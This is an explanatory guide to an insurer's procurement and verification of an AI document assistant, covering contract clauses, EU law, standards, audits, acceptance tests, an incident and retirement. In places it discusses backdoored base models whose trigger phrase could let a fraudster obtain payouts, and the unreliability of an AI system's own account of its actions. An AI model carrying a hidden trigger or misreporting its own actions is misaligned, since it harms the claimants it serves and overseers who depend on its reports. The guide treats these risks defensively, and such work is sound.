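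Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier "pushes" without being asked from information that a consumer "pulls" by asking. The contract needs both. The software firm has to tell the insurer when it is about to replace a model, because the insurer wouldn't otherwise know. If the insurer notices a strange answer from last Tuesday, it has to be able to request that day's logs, because the firm won't know they are needed.

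A weak clause on changes might read:

> The supplier will use reasonable efforts to inform customers of material changes to the service.

The firm decides what is material, and it may honestly think that a compressed model with nearly the same benchmark scores is not. The clause also has no deadline and gives the insurer no way to refuse. A stronger version would be:

> The supplier informs the insurer at least ten working days before it changes a model, its precision, the system prompt, the search index or the host, and names the old and new versions. It keeps serving the old version until the insurer accepts the new one in writing. It may patch other software without consent, but informs the insurer within one day. If the insurer finds an unreported change, the supplier restores the old version within 30 minutes and pays for a new acceptance test.

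A weak clause on incidents might read:

> The supplier will notify the customer without undue delay after confirming a breach of customer data.

Confirmation can take weeks. A backdoored library or a theft of the fine-tuned weights may not count as a breach of customer data, and the clause does not mention incidents at the firm's own suppliers. The insurer could ask for this instead:

> The supplier informs the insurer's security desk within 24 hours of having reason to suspect that an outsider has reached the insurer's letters, the model files or the servers that run the assistant, including those of its own suppliers. It gives a fuller account within 72 hours and its findings within a month. It keeps all logs, model files and release records from the period for a year. If the supplier misses a deadline, the insurer may suspend the service without paying for it.

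The stronger clause will produce false alarms, because many suspicions are unfounded, and someone at the insurer will have to read every notice. That work seems worthwhile, because it lets the insurer learn of a real breach while it can still withhold further letters.

The duty to keep records matters as much as the deadline. A guide by lawyers at Foley, published by Mondaq, gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after an update. Without the update history and a list of components, the factory cannot show who is responsible. The lawyers also advise buyers to have the supplier represent that its records are materially accurate and complete. A representation is a statement of fact that the other side relies on, so a false entry in the bill of materials gives the buyer a legal claim.

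Foley's lawyers warn that a supplier's own attestation may not be enough in a lawsuit or for a regulator, so the contract needs audit rights. Suppliers reasonably object that audits take too much of their engineers' time. If the software firm has 500 customers and each yearly audit takes an engineer two days, the audits would take 1,000 days a year, the full working time of four or five engineers. One assessor could instead inspect the firm on behalf of all its customers, and the insurer would keep the right to its own audit after an incident or a failed test. For material that the firm will not show even to an assessor, the lawyers suggest escrow, in which a neutral party holds the documents and releases them only under agreed conditions, such as the firm's bankruptcy.

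Flow-down clauses oblige the firm to get the same terms from its own suppliers. Deadlines add up along the chain. If a search service has 72 hours to inform the firm, and the firm has 72 hours to inform the insurer, the news can take six days to reach the insurer. With 24 hours for each, it takes at most two days. If the cloud provider's standard terms allow it more than 24 hours, the firm should tell the insurer before signing, so that the two can decide who bears the risk.

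### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts some of these terms into law, mostly for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. A system's "provider" is roughly the organisation that puts it on the market under its own name.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act is the provision that deals most directly with supply chains. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added "AI model" by name to the list of supplied items.

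The document assistant probably falls outside this rule. The Act's list of high-risk uses in insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the reading of water damage claims. If the insurer started using the assistant to price health insurance, it would change the product's intended purpose and become the provider. The software firm would then have to give the insurer technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and let it test the system. The firm can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that the assistant may not be turned into a high-risk system. A consumer that expects its use to grow should therefore check the terms for this exclusion.

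Article 25(4) does not make clear who must have an agreement with whom. Read literally, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a separate agreement with every supplier of a component, however far up the chain. Schnurr thinks this is unworkable and proposes that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under the article. These suppliers would collect what they need from their own suppliers. He would also limit requests to information that the provider needs for a specific legal duty, and allow broader requests about components that have more influence on the system's risks.

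Schnurr's reading is easier to carry out, but it disadvantages anyone who builds on open weights. Article 25(4) exempts most components under free and open-source licences, but not general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The developer of an open-weight model therefore formally has a duty to firms it has never heard of. Under Schnurr's reading, a public licence would presumably not count as a contract about the system, so this duty would disappear. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the think tank CERRE published his paper, though the views are his own.

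Article 15 requires the finished high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" throughout its life. It gives no figures, so the provider has to document the accuracy it expects and how it measured this. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers the most capable models. The main problem for a buyer is that "appropriate" cannot serve as a threshold in the way that the insurer's 380 correct answers out of 400 can.

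Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must give firms that intend to build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum content:

- the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policies, release date and licence;
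- its architecture, number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the software and instructions needed to build it into a system;
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer curated it.

The annex does not require test results, file hashes, notice of retirement, uptime or incident reports. Developers have to record their evaluation results in a separate file, which authorities can request but customers cannot. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to keeping model documentation current and passing relevant parts to firms downstream, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The code adds little to the content of the annex. The insurer only uses a finished system, so it has no right to any of this documentation and has to get it from the software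 firm by contract.

In the assistant's case, the firm may have no claim either. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this part of Article 53, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. An exempt developer must still publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The firm could use that summary to add some detail to its bill of materials, which describes the base model's data only as "web text".

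*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places further duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, but Article 55 does not require them to tell their customers.

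The 2026 amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 15 and 25, because standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 53 and 55 kept their date of 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

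High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated text. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Suppliers of older products therefore have a legal reason to leave the design alone, which helps consumers who want a stable product but makes it harder for them to get evidence.

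### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

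The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The Act also obliges the manufacturer to inform affected users. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations that steward open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing a product. The software firm may therefore get warnings about libraries even when it has no contract with their makers.

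Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, and that the time limit for reporting can start with a customer's complaint as well as with the manufacturer's own discovery. An insurer that suspects an attack should therefore report it to the supplier in writing and note the time.

The rest of the Act applies from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers will then have to draw up a software bill of materials, but they will not have to give it to customers. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

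The Act has two gaps for the insurer. It mostly leaves out services that customers use only online, such as the assistant, unless they are a necessary part of a product the supplier sells. It also covers only security, so it doesn't require anyone to report that a new version misreads marine policies.

### Rules that bind the buyer

Some laws require buyers to secure certain terms from suppliers before signing a contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must cover data locations, service levels, help after an incident and grounds for termination. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include audit rights and a transition period on exit. In negotiations, insurers can tell a supplier that they may not legally sign without these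 clauses. The Act was written for technology services in general, so buyers need separate clauses on model changes and training on customer data.

US federal agencies buy AI under memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. M-25-22, from April 2025, directs them to use contract terms that bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and that make it easier to move data and models to another supplier. M-26-04, from December 2025, also directs them to obtain documentation for language models, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, and a way for users to report bad answers.

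For ordinary software, by contrast, the office withdrew a government-wide requirement in January 2026. Suppliers no longer have to sign a standard attestation of secure development unless an agency asks for one, and each agency decides what evidence to require. The Defense Department's "any lawful use" clause, from the same month, gives the buyer more control but no additional evidence. None of these rules gives private companies any rights, but a company can ask suppliers for documents they already prepare for the government.

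Together, these laws leave the insurer with a good deal to negotiate:

| Rule | Who receives the evidence | Properties it mainly reaches | What it leaves to contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Provider of a high-risk system | Visibility, reliability, integrity | Uptime, exit, and every product that is not high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Authorities, and users through the documentation | Reliability, integrity, confidentiality | Thresholds for the buyer's own task, version pinning |
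| AI Act, Article 53 | Firms that build on the model | Visibility | Hashes, notice of changes, service levels |
| AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and national authorities | Integrity, confidentiality | Any report to customers |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Response teams, ENISA, affected users | Integrity, confidentiality, availability | Wrong answers, most purely online services |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms | Availability, confidentiality, controllability | Model changes, use of data for training |
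| US purchasing memoranda | Federal agencies | Confidentiality, controllability, visibility | All six properties for private buyers |

### Standards and their status

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. They spare the two sides from writing every requirement themselves.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Published in April 2025 |
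| ETSI EN 304 223 | The same subject, as a European Norm | Published around the start of 2026 |
| GB/T 43698-2024 | Security of software supply chains | Recommended Chinese standard, in force since 1 November 2024 |
| ITU-T X.2211 | Security requirements over an AI system's life | Determined on 10 June 2026 |
| ITU-T X.AIssc-sm | AI supply chains of telecommunications companies | Under study, due in June 2028 |

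ETSI, a European standards body, based its requirements on a British code of practice. They are the most useful of the five for the insurer because they deal with AI and are already final. An operator must justify in writing its use of a poorly documented model, repeat evaluations on released models that it intends to use, and tell users before it updates a model. The insurer can make these duties binding by naming the standard and its version in the contract. It should add thresholds, because the standard does not specify how many test cases a model must pass. Compliance with a European Norm does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. Other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing standards for that purpose.

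The Chinese standard *GB/T 43698-2024* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024) sets requirements for both buyers and suppliers, including a "security map" of the software supply chain, and gives assessors a basis for testing. By "supplier" it chiefly means the buyer's direct supplier, and it includes code hosting platforms but not open-source communities. The standard covers software in general, so a contract for an AI product has to add terms for training data and weights.

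ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023) tracks a draft that divides an AI system's life into six stages, from planning to operation and maintenance, and sets detailed requirements for the threats across them. In mid-October the draft was still "determined", which means that a study group considers the text mature enough for governments to comment on before approval. A contract should therefore not treat it as a finished standard. The other project, at ITU-T, has the support of China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile. Buyers outside China will have to check whether those companies' needs match their own.

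### What a certificate shows

Suppliers often answer a request for evidence with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside auditor awards it after checking that the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, manages its suppliers, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor samples records and interviews staff, but does not test the product's accuracy, search the model for backdoors or compare hashes.

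Two firms could therefore hold the same certificate while one sells an assistant that is right 97% of the time and the other sells one that is right 80% of the time. Both might have an orderly process for measuring accuracy, and the second might have used a similar process to decide that 80% was enough.

The certificate also has a scope, which the supplier partly chooses. It might cover the software firm's development office but not its support centre, and it does not certify the cloud provider or the developer of the base model. The insurer should ask for the scope, the date of the last audit and the statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls and explains why the firm has left any out.

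In China, the National Certification and Accreditation Administration's *RB/T 221-2023* (2024) sets out how certification bodies should evaluate a supplier's supply chain when they certify the security of an IT product. According to its introduction, such evaluations had been incomplete and lacked a uniform standard. The certificate covers only the version that the evaluators examined, so a monthly update can soon make it outdated.

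The insurer can still use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to decide where to look first. A certified firm should have change records, risk assessments and a list of suppliers, so the insurer can ask to see those for the assistant within a few days. Failure to find them would be more informative than the certificate.

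## Accepting, monitoring and retiring a product: a worked example

When the insurer decides whether to accept the document assistant, its evidence may include a salesperson's email, a test report, a signed list of components and the results of its own tests. These vary widely in quality, so the insurer has to judge how much to rely on each item, and reassess whenever the product changes.

### Ranking the evidence

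The table lists six kinds of evidence, starting with the kind that requires the most trust in the supplier:

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | What the supplier has committed itself to | Whether it is true |
| Document, such as a log or test report | What the supplier recorded | Whether somebody altered or selected the records |
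| Signed attestation | Who made the statement, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether it was true when they signed it |
| Independent audit | That an outsider found practice and records in agreement | Anything outside the auditor's sample, and later changes |
| Consumer's own test | How the product behaved on the consumer's cases | Rare failures, and what happens on the supplier's servers |
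| Cryptographic or hardware proof | That a particular program or model ran | Whether its answers are any good |

The order is only a rough guide, because the best evidence depends on the question. A hardware proof is the best evidence of which program handled a letter, but it doesn't show whether the assistant found the right clause. The insurer needs its own test to check that.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades records from 0 to 3 by the strongest tampering they would reveal. An AI system's own account of what it did gets 0. A log that the supplier controls gets 1, because the supplier could rewrite it. A signed record gets 2 if an outsider also holds its fingerprint, which would expose later changes. A record made inside protected hardware gets 3, because the supplier could not easily have invented it. A conclusion gets the grade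 of the weakest record it depends on. If the software firm proves deletion with a signed log but lists its storage locations in an ordinary email, the insurer should be no more confident in the deletion than in the email.

An auditor also needs to be independent of the product's technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI graders from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent graders. An auditor who uses AI to check the assistant's answers may therefore learn more by adding one human reviewer than by adding several models.

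Thorough audits are expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers. The lowest level is estimated to cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months. At this level, auditors largely trust the company's statements. At the next level, which might cost $1 million or more, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and can find gaps between policy and practice, but they could still miss deliberate concealment. The paper describes the two highest levels as infeasible in January 2026. An audit of a small software firm should cost much less, but the insurer pays only $240,000 a year for the assistant, so it has another reason to share an assessor with the firm's other customers.

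### Evidence for each property

| Property | Best evidence the insurer can get | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Signature checks and hardware reports from the servers | That nobody planted behaviour before the developer signed the model |
| Availability | Its own log of test questions | That the firm and its suppliers will still be there next year |
| Confidentiality | Hardware reports, planted claim numbers, an assessor's search | That no unlisted copy of a letter exists |
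| Controllability | Timed drills for rollback, shutdown and exit | That the firm will cooperate in a real dispute |
| Reliability | Its own test on randomly chosen claims | That new kinds of claims will go as well |
| Visibility | Bill of materials entries that match the firm's files | That the list is complete, and what the base model learned from |

Most of these promises concern the future or something that did not happen, and documents cannot prove them. For these, the insurer has to rely on ways to limit its loss, such as a right to end the contract, a spare supplier or a person who reads the clause before payment.

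### What a score from 0 to 3 measures

Some schemes turn evidence into scores. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, define 62 controls, each scored from 0 to 3 by an assessor who inspects specified files or records. Several of them match the insurer's requirements:

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Floating | Partial | Pinned, not verified | Pinned and verified |
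| Release hashes | None | Hashes only | Signed hashes | Signed, with provenance in a registry |
| Model provenance | Untracked | Stated | Documented | Cryptographically signed |
| Rollback | None | Manual | Partly automatic | Automatic and tested |
| End-of-life disposal | None | Ad hoc | Defined | Enforced, with evidence |

A set of rules then uses the scores to rate how feasible various attacks are, based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. If an essential protection is missing, the attack gets the worst rating, however good the other controls are.

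The researchers tried the scheme on five open-source projects, using the 15 controls that could be checked from public files. They recalculated the ratings as if each project had top scores on up to eight of these controls, and every project still had at least one attack with the worst rating. They also added an automatic bill of materials and code scanning to copies of two projects, which improved the rating of only one of 54 attacks in each.

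Huang and colleagues state that their scheme does not estimate how often attacks or incidents will happen, and does not show compliance with any certification. It also does not measure whether the product works. A supplier that watches live results and reacts to drift gets full marks for performance monitoring, whether its assistant is right 97% of the time or 80%. Under the wording for model provenance, a signed record that describes the training data only as "web text" could arguably score 3.

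A score of 0 may mean only that the assessor found no evidence, because the scheme treats missing evidence as a missing control. Scores also depend on the assessor. Two assessors who scored the same 15 controls for two projects agreed exactly in 60% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%. For one project's vulnerability scanning, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2. If a contract required a score of at least 2 for that control, the project would have passed with one assessor and failed with the other.

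*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper on AI built into operating systems, also uses levels from 0 to 3, but records the strength of the evidence and the test outcome separately. This is more useful to a buyer, who needs to inspect a well-designed control if the evidence for it is weak, but to have it repaired if it failed its test. No common scheme exists yet. ITU-T's *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (2026), a project due in early 2028, notes the lack of a unified standard. For now, the insurer can use such scales as checklists when questioning suppliers, but should base acceptance on its own thresholds.

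### The insurer's requirement sheet

The worked case follows the insurer's purchase of the assistant from the software firm. The companies and their results are invented. The insurer puts its main requirements on one page:

| Property | Object | Threshold | Evidence | Checker | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model files on the servers | All match the manifest signed by the firm, at every load | Log of signature checks | Assessor | The server does not start |
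| Availability | The online service | 99.5% of test questions answered correctly within 20 seconds, weekdays 07:00 to 19:00 | Log of test questions | Insurer | Credit; right to leave after three missed months in a year |
| Confidentiality | Claims letters and everything derived from them | Deleted within 30 days, never used for training | Search for 20 old letters; planted claim numbers | Assessor and insurer | Deletion and a report; the firm withdraws any model trained on letters |
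| Controllability | The release in use | Return to the previous release within 30 minutes | Two timed drills a year | Insurer | No new release until the firm passes |
| Reliability | Each release offered for acceptance | At least 380 of 400 clauses right; invented clauses in under 1% of cases, with 95% confidence | Answers to cases the firm has not seen | Insurer | The insurer does not accept the release |
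| Visibility | Models and datasets in the product | A complete list ten working days before release, with every gap explained | Ten entries compared with the firm's files | Assessor | Correction before release; right to leave if the firm knew an entry was wrong |

The evidence column should also identify who writes each record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI system unless the claim specifies the policy and version, the actions and period, the records and their writers, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" for one email, but the separate server that grants permissions has no record of an approval. That email contradicts the claim, provided the server's log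 is complete.

Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A claim is undecidable if a necessary record is missing. The insurer's contract treats an undecidable verdict as a failure, because otherwise the firm could benefit from losing its logs.

### Selection

Before signing, the insurer has mostly statements and documents to go on. These are more useful for rejecting offers than for accepting them, since a supplier has little reason to invent a fact that would lose it the sale. Of the three offers compared earlier, the insurer rejects A because its supplier admits to training on customers' letters, which the insurer can believe without an audit.

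The suppliers of B and C both deny training on letters, but the insurer needs better evidence than a denial. It asks each for a sample bill of materials, its deletion settings and a trial account. On 100 claims with the names removed, neither product invents a clause. This suggests that each does so in less than about 3% of cases, which is enough to continue but not to accept either product. The insurer chooses B, the software firm's offer, because it protects the letters better and leaves the insurer more control. B also makes more mistakes than C, so the insurer sets a demanding acceptance test.

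### A test result that looks like a pass

A program can detect invented clauses by searching the policy for the text the assistant quotes. This takes little effort, so the insurer uses 1,200 cases for this part of the test. Version 4.2 invents a clause in nine of them, or 0.75%. The firm's project manager reports a pass because this is below 1%.

However, the requirement is about the true failure rate, and a product could get only nine failures by luck. The insurer therefore calculates the failure rate at which a test of 1,200 cases would produce nine or fewer failures only 5% of the time. This upper bound is about 1.3%, so the insurer cannot say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, and version 4.2 fails. A product with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce nine or fewer failures in about a quarter of tests.

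| Invented clauses in 1,200 cases | Observed rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.64% | Pass |
| 6 | 0.50% | 0.98% | Pass |
| 7 | 0.58% | 1.09% | Fail |
| 9 | 0.75% | 1.31% | Fail |

Stating the limit on the sheet as "at most six in 1,200" would have avoided the argument. An observed rate of 0.75% would be low enough only in a test of about 4,500 cases. The test is strict enough that a product with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about 60% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.3% passes about 93% of the time.

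The insurer should not raise the limit to nine after seeing the result. The firm examines the nine answers and finds that seven came from scanned policies with missing pages. In version 4.3, the assistant refers such cases to a person. The insurer tests this version on 1,200 new cases, since the firm has now seen the old ones, and finds three invented clauses. It also repeats the 400-case test, because an assistant that refers too many cases to people would invent few clauses but be of little use. Version 4.3 gets 386 of the 400 right and passes both tests.

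### A signed model with undocumented training data

The base model has a valid signature from its developer, and the firm's copy matches it. The bill of materials describes the model's training data only as "web text". The firm has asked the developer for details and received no answer.

The signature does not fill this gap. *Position* (2026), a paper on common formats for AI documentation, distinguishes the integrity of a record, which signatures protect, from its truthfulness, which an outsider has to check. The insurer has hardly any record to check. It has none of the details that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends listing in a manifest, which are each data source's exact version, origin, checksum and token count, and the processing applied to it. It also lacks the protected record that the coalition recommends keeping of the proportions in which the developer mixed the sources.

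The firm has not broken the contract, which allows an honest "unknown". The insurer still has to choose what to do about the gap:

- **Reject the model.** The firm repeats its fine-tuning on a better documented base model. This takes months, and the new model may perform worse. It is the right choice if a single planted answer could cause harm that nobody can reverse.
- **Restrict its use.** The assistant might read one claim at a time, with no web access and no ability to make payments, an arrangement that Thapa and colleagues call "bounded deployment".
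- **Accept it with a recorded exception.** A named manager accepts the risk for a limited time and gives a reason.

The insurer restricts the assistant and records an exception for the risk that remains:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is unknown | Content and origin of the data from the first round of training |
| What the insurer has | Developer's signature, matching hashes, a two-word description |
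| Who was asked | The firm on 9 September; the developer, through the firm, on 11 September; no answer |
| Reason for accepting | Changing the base model would take five months, and nobody has reported a fault in this one |
| Limits on use | No payments or web access; a person reads the clause before any payment over $5,000 |
| Extra check | Monthly comparison with a model from another developer |
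| Approved by | Head of claims |
| Ends | 31 March 2027, or at once if anyone reports a backdoor in the base model |

A fraudster who knew a trigger phrase could still gain up to $5,000 per claim, so the head of claims has to decide whether that limit is low enough. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes storing each piece of evidence with a hash and a timestamp, so that people can later establish what was known at the time.

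If the insurer later loses money through a backdoor, an evidence file like the one *AI Deployment Authorisation* describes would help show whether the manager took a known risk or the firm concealed something.

### An update

In October, the firm offers version 4.4, which uses compressed weights to save money. It sends the test report for version 4.3 and says the model has not otherwise changed. That report covers a different product, so the insurer runs 600 new cases on both versions.

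In 33 cases, one version is right and the other is wrong. Version 4.3 is right in 24 of these and version 4.4 in nine. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1.4% of tests. The insurer stays on version 4.3, and the firm keeps it running, as the contract requires.

Repeating every check after every change would be too expensive, so the insurer and the firm agree in advance which changes require which checks:

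| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Base model or fine-tuning data | All reliability tests, hashes and signatures, bill of materials, planted claim numbers, recorded exceptions |
| Compression or serving software | Paired test, hashes, hardware reports |
| System prompt or search index | Paired test, and letters that the assistant might wrongly refuse |
| New sub-processor | Deletion settings, list of storage places, invented letter with a unique web address |
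| New cloud provider | Availability log, hardware reports, rollback drill |
| Library patch | Short regression test, vulnerability scan |

Between updates, the insurer reviews its weekly sample of answers and its log of test questions. It can also monitor the software itself. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which functions a system calls during testing and raising an alarm if it later calls others. For example, if the assistant never opened an outside connection in testing but later does so in use, the insurer should find out why.

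### An incident

On 21 October 2026, the release pipeline of LiteLLM, the library that attackers had compromised earlier that year, published another compromised version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that ended up in a public repository in May and led to three stolen access tokens.

Suppose the software firm uses this library. The insurer's scanner searches the bill of materials that evening and finds that version 4.3 contains an older, safe release. But the bill of materials covers the product, not the computers used to build it. The next morning, the firm reports that one of its build machines installed the compromised version and ran it for 14 hours. The firm has to assume that an intruder obtained every key on that machine.

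1. The insurer's key service stops releasing the key to the claims letters, and staff read policies by hand. The firm replaces all the keys that were on the machine.
2. The machine could sign releases, so a signature made after the compromised version was installed is no longer good evidence. The firm restores version 4.3, and the assessor compares its hashes with those recorded at acceptance.
3. The firm claims that nobody reached the letters. The assessor checks the cloud provider's access log, which the firm cannot edit. It shows no suspicious access for 11 of the 14 hours, but the log for the other three is missing.
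4. The claim is therefore undecidable, and the contract treats it as a failure. The insurer handles the letters stored during those three hours as exposed and takes legal advice on whether to inform the claimants.
5. The service restarts once the hashes match and the new keys work. The firm extends its one-week wait for library updates to its build machines.

The insurer can carry out the second step only because the assessor kept a copy of the hashes outside the firm. If the only copy had been on the firm's own systems, the intruder might have been able to change it.

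### Retirement

Two years later, the insurer replaces the assistant with another product. It runs both on the same claims for a month before it switches, then retires the old one:

1. It collects the final export and checks that the new supplier can read it.
2. It asks the assistant for the planted claim numbers one last time, while it still has an account.
3. It disables the assistant's accounts and tokens, and watches for attempted connections for 30 days. An attempt may reveal a scheduled job that everyone had forgotten.
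4. It destroys the key to the stored letters. Every copy encrypted with that key becomes unreadable, including copies in old backups.
5. The assessor searches for anything the firm stored without that key, such as answers and error logs, and the firm signs a statement that it has deleted the rest.
6. The insurer marks the product as retired in its inventory and closes the recorded exceptions.

The insurer keeps the test results, the exceptions, and its own record of each answer and the release that produced it for as long as a claimant can dispute a decision. If it might have to reproduce an answer, it can also pay the firm to keep a sealed copy of the release. The firm may keep its fine-tuned weights, since it did not train them on the insurer's letters. The insurer has only the firm's signed statement to rely on for copies of letters that nobody listed.

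### Common errors in verification

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An old report may also have covered less than it seems to. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's AI system, describes a report that came from an offline test that did not call a model, so the audit did not treat it as a benchmark of the tools visible to the model provider at that revision. The audit labelled claims that the evidence could not settle "not established", which is fairer than calling them false. The insurer can write a release number and an expiry date on every item in its file.

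A certificate or report may cover something other than what the insurer is buying. Many suppliers offer a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls in areas such as security, availability and privacy. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. It also discusses allegations that Delve, a compliance company, produced fraudulent audit reports for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of them. A buyer can reduce the risk of relying on a fraudulent report by contacting the auditor directly and asking for one or two of the underlying records.

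Even an authentic record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring system that computed fingerprints of web pages but stopped reading each page at a limit of about 8.4 million bytes. For 74 addresses, it had read exactly up to the limit, so the fingerprints were correct but might have covered only the beginning of the page. They recommend that each record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

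Suppliers can also report only the tests that make them look best. Suppose a product invents clauses in exactly 1% of cases and so should fail the insurer's test. It would still pass a single test of 1,200 cases about 4.5% of the time. If the supplier ran 20 such tests and showed the insurer only the best result, the chance of a pass would be about 60%. The insurer should therefore choose the cases itself, or at least require the results of every test the supplier ran.

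Checks done at fixed intervals can miss most updates. If the firm releases a version every month and the assessor visits every six months, five out of six releases may be replaced before anyone inspects them. The insurer can prevent this by signing each release file after its checks are complete and configuring the servers to start only signed releases.
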